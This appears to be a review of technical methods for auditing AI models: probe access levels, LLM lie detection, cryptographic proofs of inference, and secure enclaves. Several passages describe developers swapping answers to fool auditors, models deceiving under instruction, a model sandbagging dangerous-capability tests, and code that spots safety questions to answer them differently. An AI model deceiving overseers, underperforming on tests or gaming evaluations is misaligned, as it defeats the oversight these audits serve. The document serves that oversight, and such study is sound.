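4. Choose which resources to vary. They chose access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which stands for computing power.
5. Train and score the probe at every combination of those resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
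7. Join the combinations that score equally well into level curves, which work like the contour lines that join points of equal height on a map.

If a level curve connects a point with little access and plenty of data to one with more access and less data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible. A researcher needs every level of access and the correct answers to draw the curves, so the method can help a regulator write access rules but can't be used in a live audit of a reluctant company.

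For their fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers that take five numbers, one of which marks group membership, and answer yes or no. The auditor had to estimate how much the average answer differed between the two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The auditor made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, with probes of 500 to 200,000 parameters. At the lowest level of access, it saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer. Higher levels added the logit (the raw score behind the answer) and then the classifier's three hidden layers, one at a time. The gap being estimated can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least moderate size. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages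 of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A developer could reasonably refuse to open its model's internals for this kind of audit, as long as it allowed enough queries.

However, that result depends on defining bias as a gap in outputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed language models' internal states to see how their predictions responded, and often found substantial bias where a black-box test had found little. A different black-box test confirmed the risk, so an auditor who knew which queries to send could have found it without white-box access.

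### Catching manipulated answers

Access to model internals mattered much more when the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that receives one query but reports the model's response to another. A lender, for example, might answer a question about a rejected applicant with the model's decision on a similar applicant it accepted. The auditor had to tell honest responses from substituted ones, using 1 to 1,400 queries per model and probes of up to 100,000 parameters.

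The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes or no answer, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08 and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and probably retains more information about it, added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

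Those gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, far from reliable detection, although the average includes some very small budgets. The simulated developer was also careful, choosing a substitute close to the real query whose logit was about as far from the borderline. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder version that picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, the logit alone was enough to catch it almost every time. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how hard the developer tries to deceive it.

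In this simulation, the developer passed on genuine internals, but from the wrong input. A real developer that ran the interface might fabricate them. Goyal and colleagues expect internals from many layers to be harder to fake than a single answer, but say the auditor would then need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency. This is a problem for research APIs, because the audits that most need internals may have to get them from the company suspected of cheating. A cryptographic proof that a reported answer came from a particular model and input would address the problem more directly.

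### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four open language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The researchers took conversations from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a hidden instruction tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and classified whether the reply was a lie. Access ranged from the text of the reply to hidden layers at six depths, with eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token) in between. The auditor trained a probe of about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters on 100 to 3,000 conversations.

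Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The models differed a good deal, as these average scores for the largest probe show:

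| Model | Log-probabilities, 3,000 conversations | One hidden layer, 100 conversations | One hidden layer, 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, the probe scored 0.883 with log-probabilities and 3,000 conversations, and 0.884 with one hidden layer and only 180 conversations. These two combinations lie on practically the same level curve, so on this model the probe needed about 17 times as many conversations to reach the same score with log-probabilities as with a hidden layer. A developer that wanted to keep its activations private could instead offer the auditor log-probabilities and more conversations. The auditor would lose nothing unless it could otherwise have had both the hidden layer and the extra conversations.

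On Qwen, the auditor did better with one hidden layer and 100 conversations than with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of Mistral would therefore require too little access for Qwen. The estimates of how many conversations can replace a hidden layer are also rough, because the largest samples added more conversations about the same few hundred statements. An auditor who asked a wider variety of questions might come closer to matching the results obtained with a hidden layer.

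The probe worked without the full activations. Its input was each hidden layer averaged over the whole reply, with the result compressed from several thousand numbers to 256. In a separate check with a simpler detector, the uncompressed version scored only slightly better. An interface that returned 256 numbers per reply could therefore support this audit, though it would still have to limit what someone could learn about the model by collecting many of them. Extracting the activations for the main test took 2.4 hours of GPU time across all four models, so computing cost would be a weak reason to refuse access.

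### Lies the detector had not seen

The probes scored much lower when Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies. In one set, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from someone who had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gave. In the last, it described itself as the opposite of what it usually claimed to be. With the most data and every layer, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the others. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing.

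More training data and deeper access sometimes lowered the scores. For probes that could see hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 conversations lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028, depending on the layer. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama and Mistral probes did best with log-probabilities alone, though their scores of about 0.57 and 0.56 were still poor. This is probably because the probes were learning how a model behaves when ordered to lie, and hidden layers gave them more detail about that. An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users on its own initiative has no ready supply of labelled examples, so the figure of 0.67 is probably the more realistic guide, and may even be optimistic.

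Goyal and colleagues did not study human auditors, who could follow a hunch, choose each question based on the last answer or ask to see a document. Their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor with the same resources could achieve, since a better method might do more. The classifiers were tiny. The language models were large enough for real use, but the researchers tested them on only one kind of audit. The results are good evidence that the right level of access varies with the task, but they don't provide a number that a legislature could write into law.

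### Access for tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may need yet another mix of access, and the work on them is less experimental. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, and consulted experts. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate factors, any of which can limit an evaluation. Time is easy to overlook in an argument about trade secrets, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to a model's activations is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to write tools to read them.

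One proposal defines three levels of access. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 combines limited access to internals with substantial information, and is meant for releases with a significant jump in ability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and is meant for step changes in ability or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. The proposal matches these levels to the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to increase with the level of assurance an audit is supposed to provide.

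Charnock and colleagues point out that better access reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. An evaluator who can rerun a test and learn how the developer set up the model is less likely to overstate a risk, so developers have a self-interested reason to allow more access.

For some dangerous capabilities, the most useful concession may be a version of the model without the usual safeguards, like the one METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than access to internals. Charnock and colleagues count access to such a version as black-box. It reveals no weights or training methods, but a malicious evaluator could use the model to plan a real attack, so the developer would have to worry more about misuse than about trade secrets.

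## Cryptographic proofs and encrypted computation: what they establish and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof would stop a developer from swapping answers, as the developer did in Goyal and colleagues' simulation. The developer sends a file with each answer that it could not feasibly have made without running one particular model on that exact question. The auditor can check the file without seeing the model's weights. Neither side has to trust a chip maker, but both have to trust that a few mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

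### An audit by proof

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, described how a developer could prove benchmark results about a private model. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no back-and-forth.) An audit on their pattern has six steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights W. It can be as simple as C = H(W, ρ), where H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and ρ is a random number that the developer keeps secret. Nobody can feasibly work back from C to W, and the developer can't feasibly find other weights that give the same C.
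2. The developer rewrites the model f as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and table look-ups on whole numbers. A set-up program turns the circuit into a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for the auditor: Setup(f) → (pk, vk).
3. The auditor sends a question x.
4. The developer runs the model, gets y = f(x, W), and keeps every intermediate value.
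5. The developer computes a proof: Prove(pk, C, x, y, W, ρ) → π.
6. The auditor runs Verify(vk, C, x, y, π), which returns accept or reject.

If the auditor accepts, then except with a tiny probability the developer knows some W and ρ for which

C = H(W, ρ) and y = f(x, W).

The auditor learns nothing else about W. The developer also fixes the weights before it sees the test questions, so it can't train that model on them, though it could still train the next one.

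### One linear layer by hand

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a tiny case is enough to show how a proof can check it. Suppose the secret weights are a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the auditor's input is x = (5, 2). The layer's output is

y = (2·5 + 1·2, 3·5 + 4·2) = (12, 23).

The developer has committed to the four weights with a scheme that is slightly more sophisticated than a plain hash and lets it prove the value of a chosen weighted sum of them. The developer now reports y.

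The auditor picks a random number, say 3, and blends the two outputs with the multipliers 1 − 3 and 3: −2·12 + 3·23 = 45. Blending the rows of the matrix in the same way gives (5, 10), and 5·5 + 10·2 is also 45. The auditor can't do that second sum without the weights, so the developer sends a polynomial instead:

g(t) = (5 + 5t)(5 − 3t) = 25 + 10t − 15t²

At t = 0 and t = 1, the first bracket equals the two entries of the blended row, and the second equals the two entries of x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 25 + 20 = 45, then picks another random number, say 4. The polynomial gives g(4) = −175. The auditor knows x and can work out that the second bracket is −7, so the first must be 25. That bracket is a weighted sum of the secret weights, with multipliers that follow from 3 and 4:

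6·2 − 8·1 − 9·3 + 12·4 = 25

The developer proves against its commitment that this sum really is 25, and the auditor accepts.

Suppose the developer had reported (12, 24). The blend would have come to 48, and the developer would have needed a false polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 48. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the false one. This works only if the developer sends g before it knows the random number. In practice, the developer derives each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the proof can be a single file instead of an exchange of messages.

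The method, called sumcheck, reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of proof systems and their hardware. A row of a million weights therefore takes about 20 rounds, and the auditor never has to redo the multiplication.

The example also leaked information about the weights. The number 25 gives one equation in four unknown weights, and four such equations would usually be enough to solve for all of them. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks that hide these values. Solberg (2026) estimates that *Sable*, a fast proof system without such masks, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

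Real models also round numbers and apply functions that aren't sums. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, check a rounded division b = round(a/c) with the equation

2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

To divide the output 23 by 4 and round to the nearest integer, the developer shows that 2·23 + 4 = 50 = 8·6 + 2, so the rounded result b is 6. The proof must also show that the remainder r is between 0 and 7. Otherwise the developer could claim that b = 5, since 50 = 8·5 + 10. For functions that are harder to express as arithmetic, the circuit contains a table of valid input-output pairs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

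Computers do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so numbers that grow too big wrap around to zero and a false equation can come out true. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and he spends much of his paper proving that no quantity in the model gets that large.

### From a toy model to 400 billion parameters

Generating a proof takes much more work than the computation it covers. Xia and colleagues give several reasons, including that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much wider numbers. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. To prove one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, a prover allocated GPU memory layer by layer, about 2.9 terabytes in total.

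Early systems could therefore handle only small models. The most demanding model that South and colleagues proved was nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Each token took 46 minutes to prove, and the proving key filled 219 gigabytes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved training as well as answers, for image classifiers and a film recommender. In their protocol, ZkAudit, an auditor can ask for any function of the committed weights and data, and the developer returns the result with a proof. They priced a test of whether the recommender had suppressed a given film at between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on precision, and a copyright check of about 1,000 flower pictures at $108. The most expensive audit, which required retraining the recommender to see how a change would have affected it, cost $8,456. They compared this with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays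 for a financial audit, but the comparison favors ZkAudit because the recommender was small.

Until recently, cryptographic proofs seemed impractical for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cited 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and extrapolated that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate pass for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole sequence at once. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

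In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. One H100, a data-centre GPU, proved about 110 tokens a second. By Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. Solberg's Sable, which also appeared that November, proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, also on one GPU.

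A developer can also save work by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the developer cuts the model into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. The auditor picks a few chunks at random, and the developer proves those, along with the chunks that handle the question and the answer. Lim and Yong ran this once on Llama 2 70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22 per cent of the time needed to prove all 47.

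| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 2,781 s | 2.7 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | one full pass | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | up to 8 tokens, every chunk | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 26 MiB | No |
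| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | up to 8 tokens, 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 46 s | 4.3 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s | 17 s | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The zkLLM figures are measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average over requests proved in batches of 24. The hardware ranges from ordinary processors to one top-end GPU, so the table is a better guide to what is possible than to which system is fastest. Even on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the figures vary widely. Xia and colleagues list 21.8 seconds for the system Qu, Sun and colleagues designed in *zkGPT*. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens with another prover, and *NanoZK* (2026) projected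 about 14 minutes on a single processor without a GPU. The company Attestable reports at least 53 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, but it has not published its code.

FlashProve achieves its speed under several restrictions. Solberg points out that by default a proof covers only the last token of the window. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. The context can't exceed 1,024 tokens. The architecture stays visible, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate might leak information about the weights. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, and the developer has to repeat it after about 16 million requests.

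Proving a finite test is manageable. Ten thousand questions that each fill a 1,024-token window would take FlashProve about 26 hours on one GPU, and the proofs would total under 200 gigabytes. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A developer whose model resembled these models could hardly refuse a question-and-answer benchmark because of the expense. Long tasks are harder to prove. An agent that spends hours breaking into a simulated network can read and write far more than the 16,384 tokens that Sable has handled in one sequence, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the length.

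None of these trials, including Anthropic's, put a real secret at risk. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to add it to its commercial Claude services.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, and the commitment binds one set of weights, not "a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. A developer could therefore commit to a well-behaved model, pass the audit with valid proofs, and serve customers a different model.

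South and colleagues respond that proofs should be required in deployment too. If the developer attaches a proof to a customer's answer, anyone can check that the proof carries the same commitment as the audited model. Since proving is slow, they suggest "predict, then prove", where the customer gets the answer at once and the proof later. But FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and no company is likely to multiply its computing bill by that much for every customer.

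A cheaper version is to prove only the answers that someone challenges. If the developer swaps models on a share s of its answers and an auditor challenges k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one swap is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A developer that cheats on 1 per cent of answers has a 95 per cent chance of being caught after 300 challenges. The auditor would have to challenge answers given to real customers, or pose as a customer, because a developer that recognises the auditor's account can send its queries to the right model. There also has to be a penalty for refusing to provide a proof because, as Lim and Yong note, a cheating developer might stop responding when it sees a challenge that could expose it.

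Partial proofs weaken this further. In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-parameter run, a single false chunk had a 3 in 161 chance of being checked, so an auditor would need 160 independent audits for a 95 per cent chance of checking it. Lim and Yong also attacked their own system. When the choice of chunks depended only on a hash of the developer's commitments, a dishonest developer could keep changing a commitment until the sample missed the false chunk. Each attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. The auditor can prevent this by supplying a random number after the developer has committed.

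The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* samples much less of the computation, and the developer can commit to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds. However, its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so it would be a poor fit for a developer worried about losing them.

A more basic difficulty is that the proofs cover a whole-number copy of a model, while companies serve a floating-point version whose rounding varies slightly with the software and with how requests are grouped. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match exactly less than once in a thousand tries if the differences were independent.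 Ticong reports that none of the 192 ordinary replies Anthropic compared matched its whole-number model all the way through. An honest developer would therefore fail nearly every strict challenge unless it served customers the whole-number version.

A developer might be willing to use a whole-number version of its model. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's whole-number versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, a small loss but one that a company competing on benchmark scores would notice. FlashProve also can't check replies that involve random sampling, which Sable can if both sides fix the random seed. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove ordinary floating-point replies, with sampling, and without revealing the weights or hidden prompts. If that holds up, it would remove most of this problem. For now,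 it is the claim of a single independent researcher. The test results he highlights show that the checks didn't reject honest computations, but an auditor also needs to know that they reject dishonest ones.

### Proofs about training

An auditor may also want to know how a model was made, for instance whether the developer trained it on stolen books or on the auditor's old test questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of answers, because training is long, often random, and each step depends on the last. Xia and colleagues list a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of light fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take between one and a half and three days, which might be tolerable for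 an auditor who wants a faithful fine-tuning test. Proving a frontier model's full training run would be infeasible.

In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, without proving the training run itself. The computation required therefore doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, proving the operations the method covers took about 131 seconds. The auditor learns that the model performs as claimed, but not what went into training it.

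ZkAudit connects the weights to the training data, but only to the data that the developer committed to. A developer could have another model paraphrase a copyrighted book, commit to the paraphrase, and truthfully prove that the original text was not in the training set. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't protect against deliberately corrupted data and that it reveals the model's architecture, which matters to a developer whose secret is its design. To hide the architecture as well, a proof system would have to cover a circuit that the auditor never sees, and the auditor would then have to trust the developer's word about what the circuit computes.

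### Weak tests and faulty circuits

South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model has learned to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, the developer can produce a valid proof of its bad answers. A proof can also be valid when the benchmark questions leaked before the developer committed, or when the auditor stopped after a few careless prompts. A proof about the model also doesn't cover the software around it, such as a filter that blocks harmful replies or a tool that the model calls.

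Proofs could support better tests than the ones researchers have mostly tried. ZkAudit's design allows an audit to compute any function of the weights, so in principle the developer could run an auditor's lie detector on the model's activations inside the circuit and release only the score. This would address the worry that a developer might fabricate the activations, without showing them to the auditor. The detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained had at most about 30,000 parameters, far fewer than the model, so they should add little computation to the proof. A developer might still object that many such scores, on inputs the auditor chose, would together describe its model.

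The auditor also has to trust that the circuit matches the model and that the software checks what it should. Lim and Yong say their normalisation step accepts a range of approximate values, and that they haven't proved every value in the range leads to the same answer. Their trial also used set-up parameters generated on the spot, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs. Anthropic's team wrote a machine-checked proof of FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. An auditor would want an independent review of that code before using it to audit a company with a motive to cheat.

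### Hiding the questions

A proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer still sees the auditor's questions because it has to run the model on them. Two older branches of cryptography address this by computing on data that nobody can read.

With fully homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts a question and sends it to the developer. The developer runs the model directly on the encrypted question and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can decrypt. The developer never sees the question, and the auditor never receives the weights.

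Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares. A weight of 7 might become 12 for one party and −5 for the other. To multiply it by a public 3, each party multiplies its own share, giving 36 and −15, which add up to 21. If the other number is also secret, the parties have to exchange messages to do the multiplication. A large language model performs billions of such multiplications for every token.

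*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) lists about ten attempts to apply these techniques to language models and reports that both add significant overhead, much of it communication in the multi-party case. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training a small eight-layer image network with protection against cheating participants would require up to 5 petabytes of traffic, at a cost of $450,000 in cloud charges. Because this estimate is rough and covers training, it is a poor guide to the current cost of a single answer from a language model, but it does suggest why engineers who want to test large models have mostly turned to other methods.

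Encryption also doesn't prove which model the developer ran. The developer could run a safer model on the encrypted question, and the auditor would have no way to tell. A double-blind audit of a distrusted developer would therefore need a cryptographic proof as well as encryption, with the computing overhead of both. If both sides trust the company that made the hardware, a secure enclave can hide the weights and the questions at far lower cost. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cost about 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors.

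## Secure enclaves: how they work and what laboratory prototypes achieved

Running a model in a secure enclave adds far less computing work than producing a cryptographic proof, because the chip runs the model normally and nobody has to prove the arithmetic. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra work at under 5 per cent on an Nvidia H100, citing Nvidia. But everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

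Chip makers designed enclaves for people who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. The company could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return made-up results. An auditor and a developer can have similar worries about each other.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Someone who obtained the secret numbers could sign false reports that would pass this check.

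When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory or disk gets only ciphertext. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which has room for a language model.

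Encrypted memory does not protect a model's weights if the software inside the enclave sends them to a competitor. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with remote login left on, where an administrator could sign in and change the code after the enclave had reported what it was running. An enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and outsiders need a way to check that it is running one.

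That check starts with measurement, which means hashing each layer of software before it runs. The hardware hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the core of the operating system, and so on up to the application. A common method keeps one running value m and updates it for each layer:

m_new = H(m_old, H(next layer))

Changing a single character in any layer changes the final value. A malicious layer can't restore the original value, because it would have to find an input that makes the hash function return it.

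The chip then signs the result. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report, or attestation, as

σ = Sign(sk, H(code), n)

where sk is the chip's private key and n is a random number that the auditor has just chosen. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report from a day when the machine really was running the approved software. In the design Trask and colleagues describe, the report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The auditor encrypts everything with that key, so the host can't show a report from a genuine enclave and then divert the auditor's questions to another computer.

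A hash identifies a particular piece of software but doesn't reveal what it does. Reproducible builds address this. The developers publish the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes. One honest person who does this and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Someone still has to do the work, though, and *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that this kind of openness can be costly and bring an organisation no clear immediate benefit.

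Before releasing any data, the auditor checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is correct, and that the measurements match the expected software. The developer runs the same checks before releasing the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a version for companies that run someone else's model on their own machines. The weights can be read only inside the measured software, and only after a key-release authority has checked the evidence. That authority also keeps the list of acceptable measurements, so whoever runs it could approve a different program. In an audit, each side would want to keep its own list.

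### What both sides still have to trust

The lowest layers of software in an enclave, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable, since users already rely on the manufacturer to certify the signatures. The signing key also depends on the firmware version, so a machine can't hide that its firmware is outdated. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't use it to target a particular one.

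The auditor and the developer also have to assume that the chip maker and the host won't collude against them. That seems reasonable if Intel makes the chip and an unrelated company runs the data centre. Several of the prototypes use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon is both chip maker and host, so users have to trust one company completely. That may not matter much to either party if Amazon has no stake in the audit's result. It should concern an auditor more when the company under audit also runs the cloud, as Google did in its 2026 pilot.

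Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader of the result can rely on whichever maker they trust. This would make the result harder to forge but the model's weights easier to steal, because a break in any one enclave would expose them. The arrangement would therefore suit an auditor who mainly fears cheating, but not a developer who mainly fears theft.

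Large models need GPUs, so users usually have to trust a GPU maker as well. The security firm Census Labs examined whether attestation could cover an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 together on Google Cloud, and relied on the vendors' own attestation services. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing, the industry's name for this technology, "is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". The agency advises users to adopt the technology only when the security benefit exceeds the cost of development. Researchers have also found ways to attack the hardware.

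These caveats are serious, but the fair comparison is with a developer's current arrangements. A developer that rents ordinary servers already trusts the cloud company not to copy its weights out of memory, and an enclave would reduce the need for that trust. Anthropic has published a reference design for answering customers' queries inside enclaves, meant to protect both the customers' data and the model. The design is only a sketch, but it makes it harder for Anthropic, at least, to argue that enclaves are useless for protecting weights.

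### Two millionaires and one enclave

An enclave protects its user from the machine's owner, but an audit has two users who distrust each other. The standard illustration is computer scientist Andrew Yao's 1982 millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes.

Two people can use a secure enclave to find out whose bank balance is larger without showing each other the amounts. They first agree on a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them launches it in an enclave. Both request an attestation from the enclave and check that the hash matches the program they agreed on. Each then encrypts their balance and uploads it. The person who launched the enclave can switch it off but can't see inside.

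The program must run only once. If one millionaire could keep trying new balances against the other's fixed one, each answer would halve the range of possibilities, and 20 answers would pick out one figure from about a million. Deleting the data and shutting down prevents this, because another run would need the other person's consent.

In an audit, the weights and the test questions take the place of the two bank balances. The agreed program runs the model on the questions and releases a score. A real audit usually combines several pieces of software from different sources, and approving each piece separately doesn't show what they might do together. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for collaboration between parties who distrust each other, makes this criticism of an earlier platform, Cocos AI. Cocos records which datasets and algorithms are in a run, and the attestation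 can include that record. But the record doesn't define how data may move between the components, so two programs inside the same enclave could collude or try to send data out.

### Hidden code and the allow-list

The millionaires could both read the whole program before trusting it, but an AI developer may not want to show an auditor its inference code, which could reveal the model's architecture. The auditor may not want to show the developer its scoring method either. Each would then be sending secrets into an enclave that runs code the other has kept hidden.

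Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the hidden code into small pieces. Even secret inference code consists largely of ordinary operations from public libraries like PyTorch, such as adding two tables of numbers. The secret is which operations the company uses and in what order. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave checks that those parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. None of these functions can open a network connection or write data somewhere it could leak. The auditor sees the rest of the code and an attestation that the hidden parts passed the check. Both sides must approve the code before it runs. The auditor can hide parts of its own code under the same rule.

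Auditors can practise writing code for a model they can't see by using a mock version that the developer uploads, and developers can do the same with a mock benchmark.

An allow-list restricts where data can go, but not what the hidden code computes. Using only permitted functions, a dishonest developer could write inference code that recognises typical safety questions and answers them more cautiously. A dishonest auditor could write a scoring function that hides a few of the model's weights in the later decimal places of an average, though rounding the score would prevent most of this. The developer's trick is harder to stop, but the auditor would have a record of exactly which code the developer used and could ask whether customers get the same code.

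The method also depends on the developer using public components. Google's pilot with Gemini did not fully meet this condition because parts of the model's software were proprietary.

### A benchmark inside an enclave

The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built at the University of Cambridge in 2025 turns these mechanisms into a complete protocol for a benchmark audit. It has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer sends the encrypted weights to an enclave that makes a smaller copy by storing each weight less precisely. The attestation links the hash of the copy to the hash of the original, so that anyone can check where the copy came from.
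2. The developer uploads the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. The code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall result. The enclave publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the audit, and a public log keeps it.
3. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each customer receives, with every answer, an attestation linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

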